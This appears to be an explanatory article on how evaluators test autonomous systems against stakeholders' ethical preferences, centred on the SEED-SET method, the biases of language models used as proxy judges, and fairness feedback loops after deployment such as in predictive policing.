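When nobody can supply a complete model, Akintunde and colleagues suggest using metamorphic properties, which are rules about how behaviour should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the situation. For example, a tester could replace a male pedestrian with a female one and check that the car brakes just as hard, without knowing the ideal braking distance. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses such relations to generate test scenarios automatically, partly because individuals and countries disagree about moral principles. But these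 tests can detect only inconsistency, so a car that brakes too late for everybody would pass.

### How SEED-SET works

SEED-SET is a method for finding useful scenarios with few simulations and few judgments. Parashar and colleagues, from MIT and the defence company Saab, presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. DARPA partly funded the work. They argue that methods such as adaptive stress testing assume evaluators can run many simulations with few resources, which is often not possible for real systems.

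SEED-SET assumes that the agent and the stakeholder's preferences don't change, that the stakeholder is honest, and that the list of metrics is complete. The stakeholder's answers may be inconsistent, as long as they vary randomly around a stable utility function. The evaluator must also set the range of possible scenarios before testing starts.

SEED-SET uses one Gaussian process to learn the map from scenario to metrics and another to learn the map from metrics to utility. The second learns from pairwise comparisons through the probit formula. For a scenario that nobody has simulated, the first model gives a range of likely metrics, such as coverage between 50% and 70%, and SEED-SET averages the second model's predictions over that range.

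An ordinary Gaussian process becomes slow as data accumulate, because its computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, *n*. Parashar and colleagues use variational Gaussian processes, which summarise the data with fewer points, *m*, so the computation grows with *n* × *m*². With 10,000 observations and 100 summary points, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 10,000.

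To decide what to test next, SEED-SET uses an acquisition function, a formula that scores possible tests:

*V*(*x*) = *I*(*g*; *y*) + E[ *I*(*h*; *z*) + *h*(*y*) ]

Here *g* is the model of the metrics, *h* is the model of the stakeholder's utility, and *z* is the answer to a comparison. *I* stands for mutual information, the amount by which one quantity is expected to reduce uncertainty about another. E is an average over the metrics and utilities that the models consider likely. The formula adds three terms:

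- **Information about the metrics** is high where the first model cannot yet predict what will happen. In *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, the team gives it as ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²/η²), summed over the metrics, where σ is the uncertainty of a prediction and η is the typical measurement noise.
- **Information about preferences** is high where an answer from the stakeholder would teach the second model a lot about her values.
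- **Expected preference** is the utility that the stakeholder would probably assign to the outcome.

The first two terms favour exploration, and the third favours scenarios that already look promising to the stakeholder. Suppose the evaluator is choosing among three scenarios for the advocate, with one uncertain metric and a noise level of 0.1. For a scenario unlike any tested so far, σ is 0.3, so the first term is ½ ln(1 + 9) = 1.15. For the other two, σ is 0.05, and the term is 0.11. The remaining numbers are also invented:

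| Scenario | Information about metrics | Information about preferences | Expected preference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike any earlier test | 1.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.45 |
| Predictable outcome, advocate's view unclear | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Predictable outcome she probably likes | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The unfamiliar scenario is tested first. After the simulator runs it, its first term drops to around 0.11 and its total to 0.41, so the second scenario now ranks highest. Once the advocate gives her view of that one, the third ranks highest. The search thus shifts gradually from exploring to finding favourites.

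The balance depends on how the evaluator scales the utilities. Doubling both the advocate's utilities and her noise doesn't change the predictions about her choices, but it doubles the third term. The totals become 1.65, 1.41 and 1.76, so the search first picks the scenario she probably likes. The team's diagram of the method includes normalisation steps, which can set the scale, but someone still has to decide how much a unit of information is worth in units of utility.

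In practice SEED-SET picks scenarios in pairs, so that each round produces one comparison. In the grid study, the procedure was as follows:

1. Collect answers to 10 randomly chosen comparisons and fit both models.
2. Search for the pair of scenarios with the highest acquisition score.
3. Simulate both scenarios and record their metrics.
4. Ask which outcome is better by the stakeholder's criterion.
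5. Add the metrics and the answer to the data, update both models, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A language model answered the comparisons in all the experiments, although a person could do so instead.

### Preference exploration

The earlier method closest to SEED-SET is Bayesian optimization with preference exploration, by Lin and colleagues. Like SEED-SET, it uses one Gaussian process for the metrics and another for the decision-maker's utility. But it alternates between two stages. The decision-maker first compares pairs of outcomes in an uninterrupted session, and then the researchers run a batch of experiments.

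This separation lets Lin and colleagues ask about outcomes that no experiment has produced. They draw a plausible version of the outcome model and choose questions from the outcomes it allows, so they don't waste questions on combinations such as full coverage at no cost.

They choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the better option. Suppose the utilities of two plans are each equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. There is a 75% chance that at least one is worth 0.8, so the expected utility of the better one is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A pair with known utilities of 0.6 and 0.1 scores only 0.6, and asking about it would be pointless. Lin and colleagues proved that if the decision-maker makes no errors, choosing pairs by this score gives the most useful next question for selecting a final outcome. If she does make errors, the loss is at most proportional to the amount of noise.

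In tests on simulated problems, including the design of car cabs and vehicle safety, the method found better designs than every alternative except a search that knew the true utility function. The tests used three rounds of 25 questions, and the simulated decision-makers chose the worse option 10% of the time. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well as spreading them out, which helps when an operator or a resident can attend only one meeting. SEED-SET instead asks one question after each pair of simulations, so a human stakeholder would have to wait for the simulations to run before each question.

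Parashar and colleagues compared SEED-SET with four adapted versions of the earlier method and report that SEED-SET found higher-scoring scenarios. The most similar version, which also updated both models after every step, improved in much the same way but levelled off at a lower score. They argue that choosing tests with both models at once is more efficient than separating the stages. However, they ran this comparison only on the 5-point network, which has 10 parameters, and they say SEED-SET is most useful when there are many parameters. The most similar version also used a simpler rule for choosing experiments than Lin and colleagues did, one that does not explicitly account for uncertainty about the decision-maker's utility. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that SEED-SET is better than the earlier method.

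### The experiments

Parashar and colleagues ran SEED-SET on three main applications. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds, which set the random choices a program makes. To measure success, they wrote a scoring formula for each application:

| | Power grid | Fire rescue | Traffic routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a scenario describes | Where equipment goes, and limits on reactive power | The layout of buildings and trees | The start and end of a journey |
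| Metrics | Voltage uniformity, cost, coverage of underserved areas, resilience | Chemical damage, fire damage, risk of the fire spreading | Exposure of pedestrians and schools, route length |
| Scoring formula | Coverage − 0.5 × cost | Chemical damage + spread risk | Exposure + length |

On both the 5-point and 30-point grids, SEED-SET scored higher than random testing and a single Gaussian process that maps scenarios directly to value. It also scored higher than two active-learning methods that use support vector machines to draw a boundary between preferred and rejected options. Both of these methods failed on each grid.

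Those two failures are not strong evidence for SEED-SET. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the active-learning methods were designed to predict a person's answers accurately, not to find high-scoring scenarios. One of them also needs a utility function, so the researchers gave it the scoring formula. It then found good scenarios quickly at one setting, but the main results use a different one. Using the first setting would have made the comparison unfair, because SEED-SET had to learn the preferences. Still, this baseline's performance depended heavily on the setting.

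In the fire-rescue study, a simulated drone looks for burning buildings and decides for each whether to spray a chemical retardant or explore further. A scenario can include a museum, a petrol station, food courts and houses. Each scenario has 30 parameters, but only nine affect the metrics, so the search method must also handle 21 irrelevant ones. SEED-SET again scored highest.

The researchers also removed parts of the acquisition function to see what each contributed. Without the expected-preference term, the search explored too inefficiently to find many high-scoring scenarios. It did better with that term alone, and adding back the two information terms improved the score further, but by less. Most of the gain in score therefore came from looking for outcomes that matched the criterion. The information terms also helped the search cover more varied scenarios.

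The routing study compared SEED-SET only with random testing and a single Gaussian process. SEED-SET outperformed both, and the single Gaussian process got stuck on scenarios that were better than their neighbours but not the best overall.

The paper's abstract reports "up to 2×" more optimal test candidates and a "1.25×" improvement in coverage. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* defines a candidate as optimal if its score is in the top tenth, and compares methods on the same budget. If that means the top tenth of all possible scenarios, 100 random tests would include about 10 optimal ones, and a method twice as good would find about 20. "Up to" means that 2× was the best result, so "more than twice as many", the MIT News description, is a stronger claim than the paper's.

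The coverage figure describes how varied the tests were, not how well the grid covers underserved areas. In the fire-rescue study, the researchers calculated it from the standard deviation of the scenarios tested, which is an imperfect measure of variety. If half the tests set a parameter to 0 and half set it to 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, but if the tests are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is only about 0.29. The first set would score higher even though it tests no values in between. If the calculation includes all 30 parameters, a method could also raise its score by varying the 21 that have no effect.

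### What the scores measure

Both figures come from formulas that the researchers wrote, so they are only as informative as those formulas. Neither is a count of ethical failures or of agreement with real stakeholders.

In the main grid experiment, the written criterion and the scoring formula sometimes rank two plans in opposite orders. Suppose one plan leads by 0.6 on coverage but costs 2 units more. It ranks higher under the criterion, because cost matters only when two plans are within 0.5 of each other on coverage. But its score under the formula is 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4 relative to the other plan, so it ranks lower.

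The criterion and the formula can also favor different plans in near-ties, so a method could follow the stated criterion perfectly and still lose points. If one plan scores 0.4 higher on coverage but costs 0.1 units more, the criterion favors the cheaper plan and the formula favors the one with more coverage. How often this happens depends on the range of each metric. If both metrics ran from 0 to 1 and plans had independent, evenly distributed scores, the results would differ for about 23% of random pairs of plans.

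Parashar and colleagues anticipated this concern and checked the formula with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video-game players. They treated a sample of outcomes from each run as players and had the language model decide every match by the written criterion. The ratings rose in roughly the same way as the formula's scores, which is reasonable evidence that later tests in a run satisfied the criterion better than earlier ones. But the researchers note that the ratings are not directly comparable between methods, so this check cannot confirm that SEED-SET outperformed the other methods. Matches between the best outcomes of different methods would have tested that more directly.

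Under the fire-rescue criterion, the evaluator prefers the more difficult scenario, defined as the one with more damage, and specifically scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of spread. A top score therefore means a disaster, not an outcome that a stakeholder would like, as it does in the grid study. In the routing study, high scores also go to bad outcomes, namely long routes that pass close to schools and pedestrians.

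Searching for bad outcomes is a sensible way to test an agent, but the resulting scores measure the difficulty of the scenarios rather than the agent's ethical alignment. They do not clearly measure the agent's mistakes either. The risk of spread depends only on how close together the buildings are, so the search can raise it without any change in what the drone does. Likewise, a journey between two distant points will be long whichever route the planner picks. SEED-SET could therefore have the same weakness that Corso and colleagues found in adaptive stress testing, which is that the search can find cases where the agent had no better option.

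The fire score also does not directly count fire damage, although most stakeholders would want to know if a petrol station burned down because the drone failed to spray it.

The grid study has the opposite problem because the third term of the acquisition function draws the search towards plans the stakeholder likes. This search will mostly find successes, although the project's web guide describes SEED-SET as finding the scenarios most likely to reveal ethical failures. An evaluator looking for failures would have to reverse the criterion, as the fire study does, or the sign of the third term.

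### Which agent the grid study tests

Evaluators test an agent by putting it in a situation and observing what it does. In the fire study, the situation is the layout of the buildings, and the drone decides whether to spray. But the researchers simulated the drone's flight only once, in a circle, and reused that path for every layout. The museum never comes into view along this path. The study can therefore test how the drone decides whether to spray, but not where it chooses to look.

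The grid study is harder to interpret as a test of an agent because the scenario is the plan. SEED-SET proposes the plan, the simulator calculates the resulting voltages, and no separate agent chooses anything. In their appendix, Parashar and colleagues describe the task as finding deployments with high utility, which makes it a design problem, like designing vehicles in the study by Lin and colleagues.

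MIT News reports, as an example, that SEED-SET can identify power distribution that favours richer areas during peak demand. The method might be able to do this, but the grid experiment does not demonstrate it because none of the 40 numbers represents demand or the time of day.

To test the agent in the grid example, the evaluator would instead use scenarios that describe the agent's circumstances, such as the city's budget, the demand for power and the damage from a storm. The agent would propose a plan for each scenario, and the simulator would calculate the plan's metrics. She could then apply the same kind of rule as Akintunde and colleagues and compare the agent's plan with the best plan available.

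Suppose the agent recommends Plan A whatever the budget. The advocate values Plan A at 0.20 and Plan B at 0.42. With $35 million, the agent could have recommended Plan B, so the gap is 0.22. With $20 million, only Plan A is affordable, so the gap is zero. The advocate gets an outcome worth 0.20 to her in both cases, but only the first counts against the agent. A search for the largest gap would select the first scenario, whereas a search for the worst outcomes would rank the two scenarios equally.

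SEED-SET's grid search could still help here. The evaluator needs to know the best available plan for each set of circumstances, and the grid study shows that the method can find plans a stakeholder values highly.

### Limits and random checks

Parashar and colleagues say that the method can handle tens of thousands of observations but would need further changes to handle hundreds of thousands. Its Gaussian processes also assume that the similarity of two scenarios depends only on the distance between them. This can be wrong for a power grid, where a small extra load may have no effect under normal conditions but cause a blackout when the lines are nearly full. They suggest more flexible models for such cases, though these usually need more data.

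Parashar and colleagues assume that the list of metrics is complete. They argue that people normally judge outcomes by a defined set of attributes, but accept that tests can be inaccurate if a metric is missing. Chuchu Fan, the project's senior researcher, told MIT News that the team wanted to find the "unknown unknowns". The method can find unexpected combinations of known settings and metrics, but it can't find a harm that none of the metrics measure.

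No real stakeholders took part in the experiments. The researchers told MIT News that they still need a user study to learn whether the scenarios help people make decisions. In mid-2026, the project page still listed the code as "To be released soon", which made it harder for others to check the results.

Yingke Li, another team member, explained the reason for choosing tests: "We don't want to spend all our resources on random evaluations." That is a good reason to choose most of the tests, but an evaluator should still make some of them random. If 30 of 100 chosen scenarios reveal a failure, the agent's overall failure rate isn't necessarily 30%, because the search may have deliberately looked for failures. SEED-SET's acquisition function also ignores how likely a scenario is, whereas adaptive stress testing accounts for it. The evaluator can estimate the failure rate by drawing a separate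 set of scenarios at random from realistic conditions. If the agent passes all of 100 such scenarios, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 3%.

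## Using a language model in place of stakeholders

SEED-SET needs an answer to a comparison question after every pair of simulations. In the published experiments, the answers came from a proxy evaluator, a language model that answers in place of a stakeholder. Parashar and colleagues used one because people can answer only so many questions, and unbiased experts are expensive and, in little-studied fields, hard to find.

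The number of comparisons can grow quickly. To check their scoring formula, the researchers had the language model compare every possible pair in a sample of outcomes. A sample of 100 outcomes contains 4,950 pairs, which would take a person almost 14 hours at ten seconds per pair.

Expert bias is a less convincing reason to use a language model. An engineer who checks a metric should be impartial, but a community advocate should favour her community, and removing that partiality would remove the information the evaluator wants. The evaluator could instead fit a utility function to 40 of the advocate's own answers, which can predict her answers to any number of further comparisons as long as the metrics capture what she cares about. A language model is more useful when outcomes are described in words, or when the evaluator wants to try out a test before recruiting anyone.

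The prompt for the power-grid study has four parts:

- the task, which is to compare two ways of installing equipment on a 30-point network;
- the metrics, which are four numbers for each outcome, with a note on whether higher or lower is better;
- the criterion, which is the written rule that puts coverage before cost;
- the form of the answer, which is "1" or "2" followed by a justification.

The fire-rescue prompt is similar but requires only the number as an answer and includes the instruction "Do not create your own rules". Neither prompt lets the model answer that the outcomes are equally good or that it cannot decide.

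### Applying a rule and predicting a judgment

Using a language model as a proxy to apply a rule that a stakeholder has already stated requires different evidence from using it to predict what she would say where she has stated no rule.

When a proxy applies a rule, the text of the rule determines the correct answer, so the evaluator can check the proxy by working out the answers herself, without consulting anyone. She doesn't need a language model for the grid criterion, because a few lines of code would apply it without error. A language model helps when the rule contains ordinary words that a program can't interpret, as in "avoid plans that isolate elderly residents".

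When a proxy predicts a stakeholder's judgment, only the stakeholder can supply the correct answer. Suppose the advocate's stated rule is to prefer the plan with more coverage, and the cheaper one if coverage is equal. Two plans both cost $35 million and reach 54% of underserved households, but the same district loses power in every serious fault under one plan, while the failures rotate between districts under the other. Her rule doesn't distinguish between them, but a proxy that must answer "1" or "2" will still pick one, and the evaluator will record that choice as the advocate's preference.

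A proxy could follow every stated rule and still get this question wrong, because applying the rules does not require knowing what the advocate thinks about rotating failures. Success at applying rules is therefore not evidence that a proxy can predict a stakeholder's judgments. Even where a rule exists, the proxy's answers may not match those judgments, since people often can't state their own trade-offs accurately. For example, the advocate might see a plan that her rule favours and immediately reject it.

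### SEED-SET's checks

Parashar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the proxy by repeating the fire-rescue study with different settings. They tried five values of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. They also tried three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini) and three versions of the prompt. ChatGPT wrote two of the versions, making either the task or the criterion vaguer.

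The researchers then averaged the scores of the scenarios that the search found in its last ten rounds. The average was 5.23 with the original settings, 5.4 across temperatures, 5.26 across prompts and 5.37 across models. These differences are small compared with the ordinary variation between runs, which had standard deviations between 0.56 and 0.58.

This is good evidence that the search doesn't depend on one exact prompt or model. But the score measures the scenarios found rather than the individual answers, and a search can reach similar scenarios even if the proxy answers some questions differently. Many of the questions were also probably easy. If the two metrics in the criterion, chemical damage and the risk of spread, were independent, one scenario would be higher on both in about half of random pairs. The checks also left out a simple test of whether swapping the two scenarios changes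 the answer.

Psychologists distinguish a test's validity, whether it measures what it is meant to measure, from its reliability, the consistency of its results. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to apply both standards to language models. SEED-SET's checks concern reliability. A proxy that always preferred the cheaper plan would be perfectly reliable but would misrepresent the advocate most of the time.

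The study's one comparison with real people used survey data on travel between Sydney and Melbourne. The researchers gave the language model the details of 12 randomly chosen travellers as examples. They then showed it pairs of simulated travellers and asked which of the two was more likely to prefer flying. The table compares the average profile that the model picked with the average in the real data on air travel:

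| | Real data | Model's picks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 124.8 | 115.3 | −8% |
| Party size | 1.57 | 1.53 | −3% |
| Waiting time | 46.5 | 86.9 | +87% |
| Household income | 41.7 | 63.3 | +52% |
| Vehicle cost | 97.6 | 135.2 | +39% |
| Combined cost of money and time | 113.6 | 152.7 | +34% |

Parashar and colleagues list income, travel time and party size as the three closest matches, although average income is off by a larger percentage than either cost. They attribute the gaps in waiting time and income to the simulator, which generated long waits too often and did not reproduce the skew in real incomes.

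That explanation is plausible, but it also weakens the good results, because the simulator can cause matches as well as mismatches. The researchers took the simulator's ranges from the real data, so a proxy that chose at random might also have come close on party size. A better test would show the model pairs of real travellers it had not seen and count how often it identified the one who flew.

The experiments included no real stakeholders, so nobody could compare the proxy's ethical judgments with theirs. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can be sensitive to prompts and context, and recommend ongoing checks against human values.

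### Sensitivity to wording

Where no rule settles a question, a proxy's answer depends partly on the model's own tendencies, some of which have nothing to do with the moral question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 problems. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. For the grid, a proxy with this bias would tend to favour leaving the network as it is, the opposite of what the advocate wants.

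A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", while people did not. The models' advice could reverse when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite. Both biases appeared again in a study with 491 people that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. The probable cause is the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Dolan reports that a chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, but the version without this training did not, nor did a version trained on data from psychology experiments.

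Newer models still have problems of this kind. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations. Every configuration showed at least one bias caused by the form of the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning usually answered "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it.

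GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang reversed the questions in this way. But when he replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it leaned strongly towards whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. An evaluator who checked only reversed yes-or-no questions would have missed this bias. It should not arise in a choice between two plans, because neither option affirms a question, but the order and labels of the plans can still affect the model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

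Huang also found ways to get more consistent answers. When the models rated each course of action separately, their positions typically varied by only about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1 across 24 versions of the question. Huang also had the models explain their decisions in their own words and used a separate model to classify those decisions. The classifications typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings. An evaluator can therefore ask a proxy to rate each plan separately or explain its choice, instead of answering only "1" or "2". This shows her the model's judgment more clearly, but she still has to find out whether the advocate shares it.

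Irrelevant text can also change a language model's answers. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short stories and pictures with no bearing on the moral question, such as a pleasant picnic, a bad smell or a photograph of garbage, and added them to existing moral tests. When both options broke some moral rule, the stories changed the probability that a model chose an option by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even when one option was clearly right, unpleasant stories made a small Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose it. In a test of everyday situations, the average change reached 48 points for one model.

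Some of this effect comes from adding any text. In the cases with a clear answer, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right choice by at most 9 percentage points compared with neutral stories. Three of the four models tested with stories were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the effect may be smaller in the best current models. SEED-SET's prompts contain little besides numbers and instructions, which gives some protection. An evaluator would remove that protection by adding a vivid account of last winter's blackout to help the proxy represent the advocate.

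The way a prompt describes people carries a similar risk. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) varied only the pronoun, the number of people or their gender in 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard". Nine models classified the resulting 14,850 sentences as fair or unfair, and consistently favoured non-binary subjects and disfavoured men. If a grid prompt refers to people in one district as "he" and in another as "they", the wording alone could affect the verdict.

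### Whose values a model reflects

A language model's answers could be consistent and still reflect values other than the stakeholders'. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 short descriptions, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The study used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

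The models ranked the types of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Almost every company's larger and more capable models were further from the human average than its smaller ones.

Kirgis calls the results preliminary because he had few questions and only one human sample, and other research conflicts with them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely. In their own study of 14 models, they found that the models' internal representations separate the moral foundations much as human labels do. This suggests that models have learned what people mean by fairness or loyalty, which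 a proxy must know to apply a rule containing those words. The evaluator still can't tell from this how much weight the model will give fairness against cost. Because the findings conflict, she should not assume that a newer model is a better substitute for a stakeholder.

The evaluator also doesn't want to model the average American. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement using 1,618 personal dilemmas from Reddit and 51,776 verdicts from its users. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the shares differed by about 34 percentage points for GPT models and 30 for a panel of several models, and the models often gave the same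 verdict nearly every time.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A single person who always gives the same verdict would also be 50 points away from an evenly divided group and only 5 points away from a group in which 95% agree with them. The study therefore shows that these models were poor substitutes for a varied population, but not that they would be poor substitutes for one person.

The models' reasons are stronger evidence of narrowness. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common values. Models given an age and gender to imitate did not match people's verdicts more closely than the best models did without these details. Russo and colleagues improved alignment by 64.3% when they gave the models values that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas, but this method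 requires asking people first.

A model told to answer as a member of a group can also misrepresent the group's views and make its members seem more alike than they are. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) found both problems when it compared four models with 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities. It warns that such prompts treat identity as if it fixed what a person thinks. A proxy told to answer "as a low-income resident" could therefore hide the views of residents who would rather have lower bills than more backup power.

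Errors can also be concentrated in the subjects that matter most for a particular test. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful 247 people in Britain and 23 models rated stereotypes to be. The ratings agreed fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and overestimated it for gender. The grid test is about poorer households, so a good overall correlation would not be enough if the proxy underestimated harms related to income.

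Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes a more optimistic case. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race or talents. Nobody can forget these things, but a language model has no class or race and has learned from the writings of many kinds of people. Neuman suggests that it might offer a "view from everywhere". Even if he is right, this would make a model useful as an impartial adviser, but a proxy for the advocate has to be partial in the way she is. Neuman also warns that a single moderate answer can conceal groups of people with incompatible values.

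### Testing a proxy before using it

Despite this evidence, a proxy may still work for a particular task, and the evaluator can test whether it does for a given group and kind of question. An early method, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person does. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons. But everyone has to answer the same questions, which is difficult if each resident has time for only a few.

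Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test needs at least three human answers to each question, which can come from different people each time. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of questions and a small panel of human answers for each.
2. Measure how well the panels agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
3. Replace one human answer in each panel with the model's answer and measure agreement again.
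4. Repeat this many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the replacement increases disagreement by less than a set margin, which is 10% by default.

For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the model may add up to 0.04, so agreement in the mixed panels can fall to 0.56. About 100 questions are often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 47%. An evaluator who tries several prompts should confirm the best one on new questions, because a prompt may pass by luck.

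For the grid, the evaluator should run the test separately for underserved households, other residents and the operator's staff. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass the test when everyone's answers are pooled, yet disagree with a smaller group. If nine out of ten people in the sample shared the operator's view, a proxy that always sided with the operator would probably pass. The questions should also include pairs that the scenario search selected, since a proxy that does well on typical plans may do badly on the unusual ones the search looks for.

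The advocate is one person, so the evaluator can't form a panel for her. The evaluator can compare the proxy's rate of disagreement with the advocate's own response stability. If the advocate gives her more common answer to difficult questions 86% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, she would contradict about 24% of her own answers when asked again. A proxy that always gave her more common answer would disagree with 14% of her answers. A disagreement rate between 14% and 24% is therefore at least as good as asking her again, while a rate of 40% means the proxy is getting her values wrong. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 8 to 10 percentage points.

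The evaluator should calculate this separately for easy questions, because a proxy could otherwise get a good overall score from those alone. People almost always answer easy questions the same way, so even a few disagreements would count against the proxy. The evaluator should also repeat a sample of questions with the plans in the opposite order and with different labels, and rerun all the tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.

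A proxy that passes can answer the routine comparisons. The evaluator should return a comparison to people if the proxy's answer changes with the order or wording, if different models give different answers, if members of the group were divided on similar questions, or if the stakeholder's stated rule doesn't settle it. If this leaves more questions than people have time for, the evaluator can start with those that would change the verdict on the agent, such as whether the advocate would accept the plan the agent recommended, and mark the others as undecided.

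## Watching for bias after deployment

An agent can pass 100 random tests and become unfair later, even if nobody changes its software. Once the agent is running, its decisions affect the data it uses for later decisions, which is called a feedback loop. People also adjust to what the agent does, and their values may move away from the ones the evaluator measured.

Suppose the grid agent also decides where to install outage sensors. The city has two districts with equal outage rates, but 60 of its 100 sensors are in the first district and 40 are in the second. If each sensor records one outage a year, the agent sees 60 outages in the first district and 40 in the second. An agent that allocates sensors in proportion to recorded outages will keep this 60:40 split indefinitely. The records will seem to confirm the allocation every year, even though they only reflect where the sensors are.

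Suppose the city buys ten new sensors a year and the agent gives them all to the district with more recorded outages. The first district's share rises to 64% after one year, 67% after two and 73% after five, when it has 110 of 150 sensors. The second district still has its original 40, so a check for cuts would miss the growing gap.

The evaluator can break this loop by dividing the outages in each district by the number of sensors there, which gives one outage per sensor in both districts. The correction is harder when the agent learns from police patrols or phone calls, because the amount of observation changes from day to day.

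### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two regions. Each day the software draws a ball and sends an officer to that region. The ball goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

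If the regions have equal crime rates, the share of each colour settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black balls usually ends up between 50% and 70% red, and further data never correct the imbalance. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one region and 11% of visits to the other, the urn eventually sends them only to the second. From an even split, the second region supplies 0.11/0.21, or 52.4%, of new records. With 52.4% of the balls, it supplies 54.8% of new records, and its share keeps growing.

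This result describes the limit after infinitely many days, and the urn can take a very long time to approach it. Starting with 100 balls of each colour, it would typically take trillions of recorded crimes before the second region had 90% of them. If the software used only the most recent 200 or so records, a few thousand new ones would be enough. PredPol, a real system that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using at the time, also trains only on recent data, and the researchers set this window to 180 days in their simulations.

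They also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, letting 1% of the balls disappear each round. The area with the most recorded incidents had an estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day and the second had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the police, but its share in the model moved towards 100%. Reports from residents reduce the error because they don't depend on where officers go. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60%.

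Ensign and colleagues discard some of the crimes officers discover to remove the rest of the error. If 90% of patrols go to one region, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In the sensor example, it would keep 40% of the first district's 60 outages and 60% of the second district's 40, leaving 24 in each. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct shares, though they remained noisy. The fix assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, which the researchers consider doubtful. They demonstrated the feedback loop only in simulations.

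Later simulations suggest which feedback loops need the closest watching. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested several algorithms on Baltimore. In 75% of the scenarios, fairness between neighbourhoods changed most slowly under long-term kernel density estimation, which smooths past crimes into a map of risk. A slow loop gives an evaluator more time to react, but a system that starts out unfair may stay unfair for longer. *FairSense* (2025) found that discovering more incidents outside known hot spots was important for long-term fairness. For the grid, this would mean giving the next sensors to the second district, which has fewer.

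### Who reports a power cut

Residents' reports can also be biased. In Tallahassee, Florida, areas that made fewer repair requests in 2018 were more likely to have long power cuts, according to *Uncertainty-aware Predict-Then-Optimize Framework for Equitable Post-Disaster Power Restoration* (2025). Crews fixed 40% of outages within two days, but over 12% of residents waited more than four days. Lower-income areas tended to wait longer (the correlation between income and outage length was −0.61).

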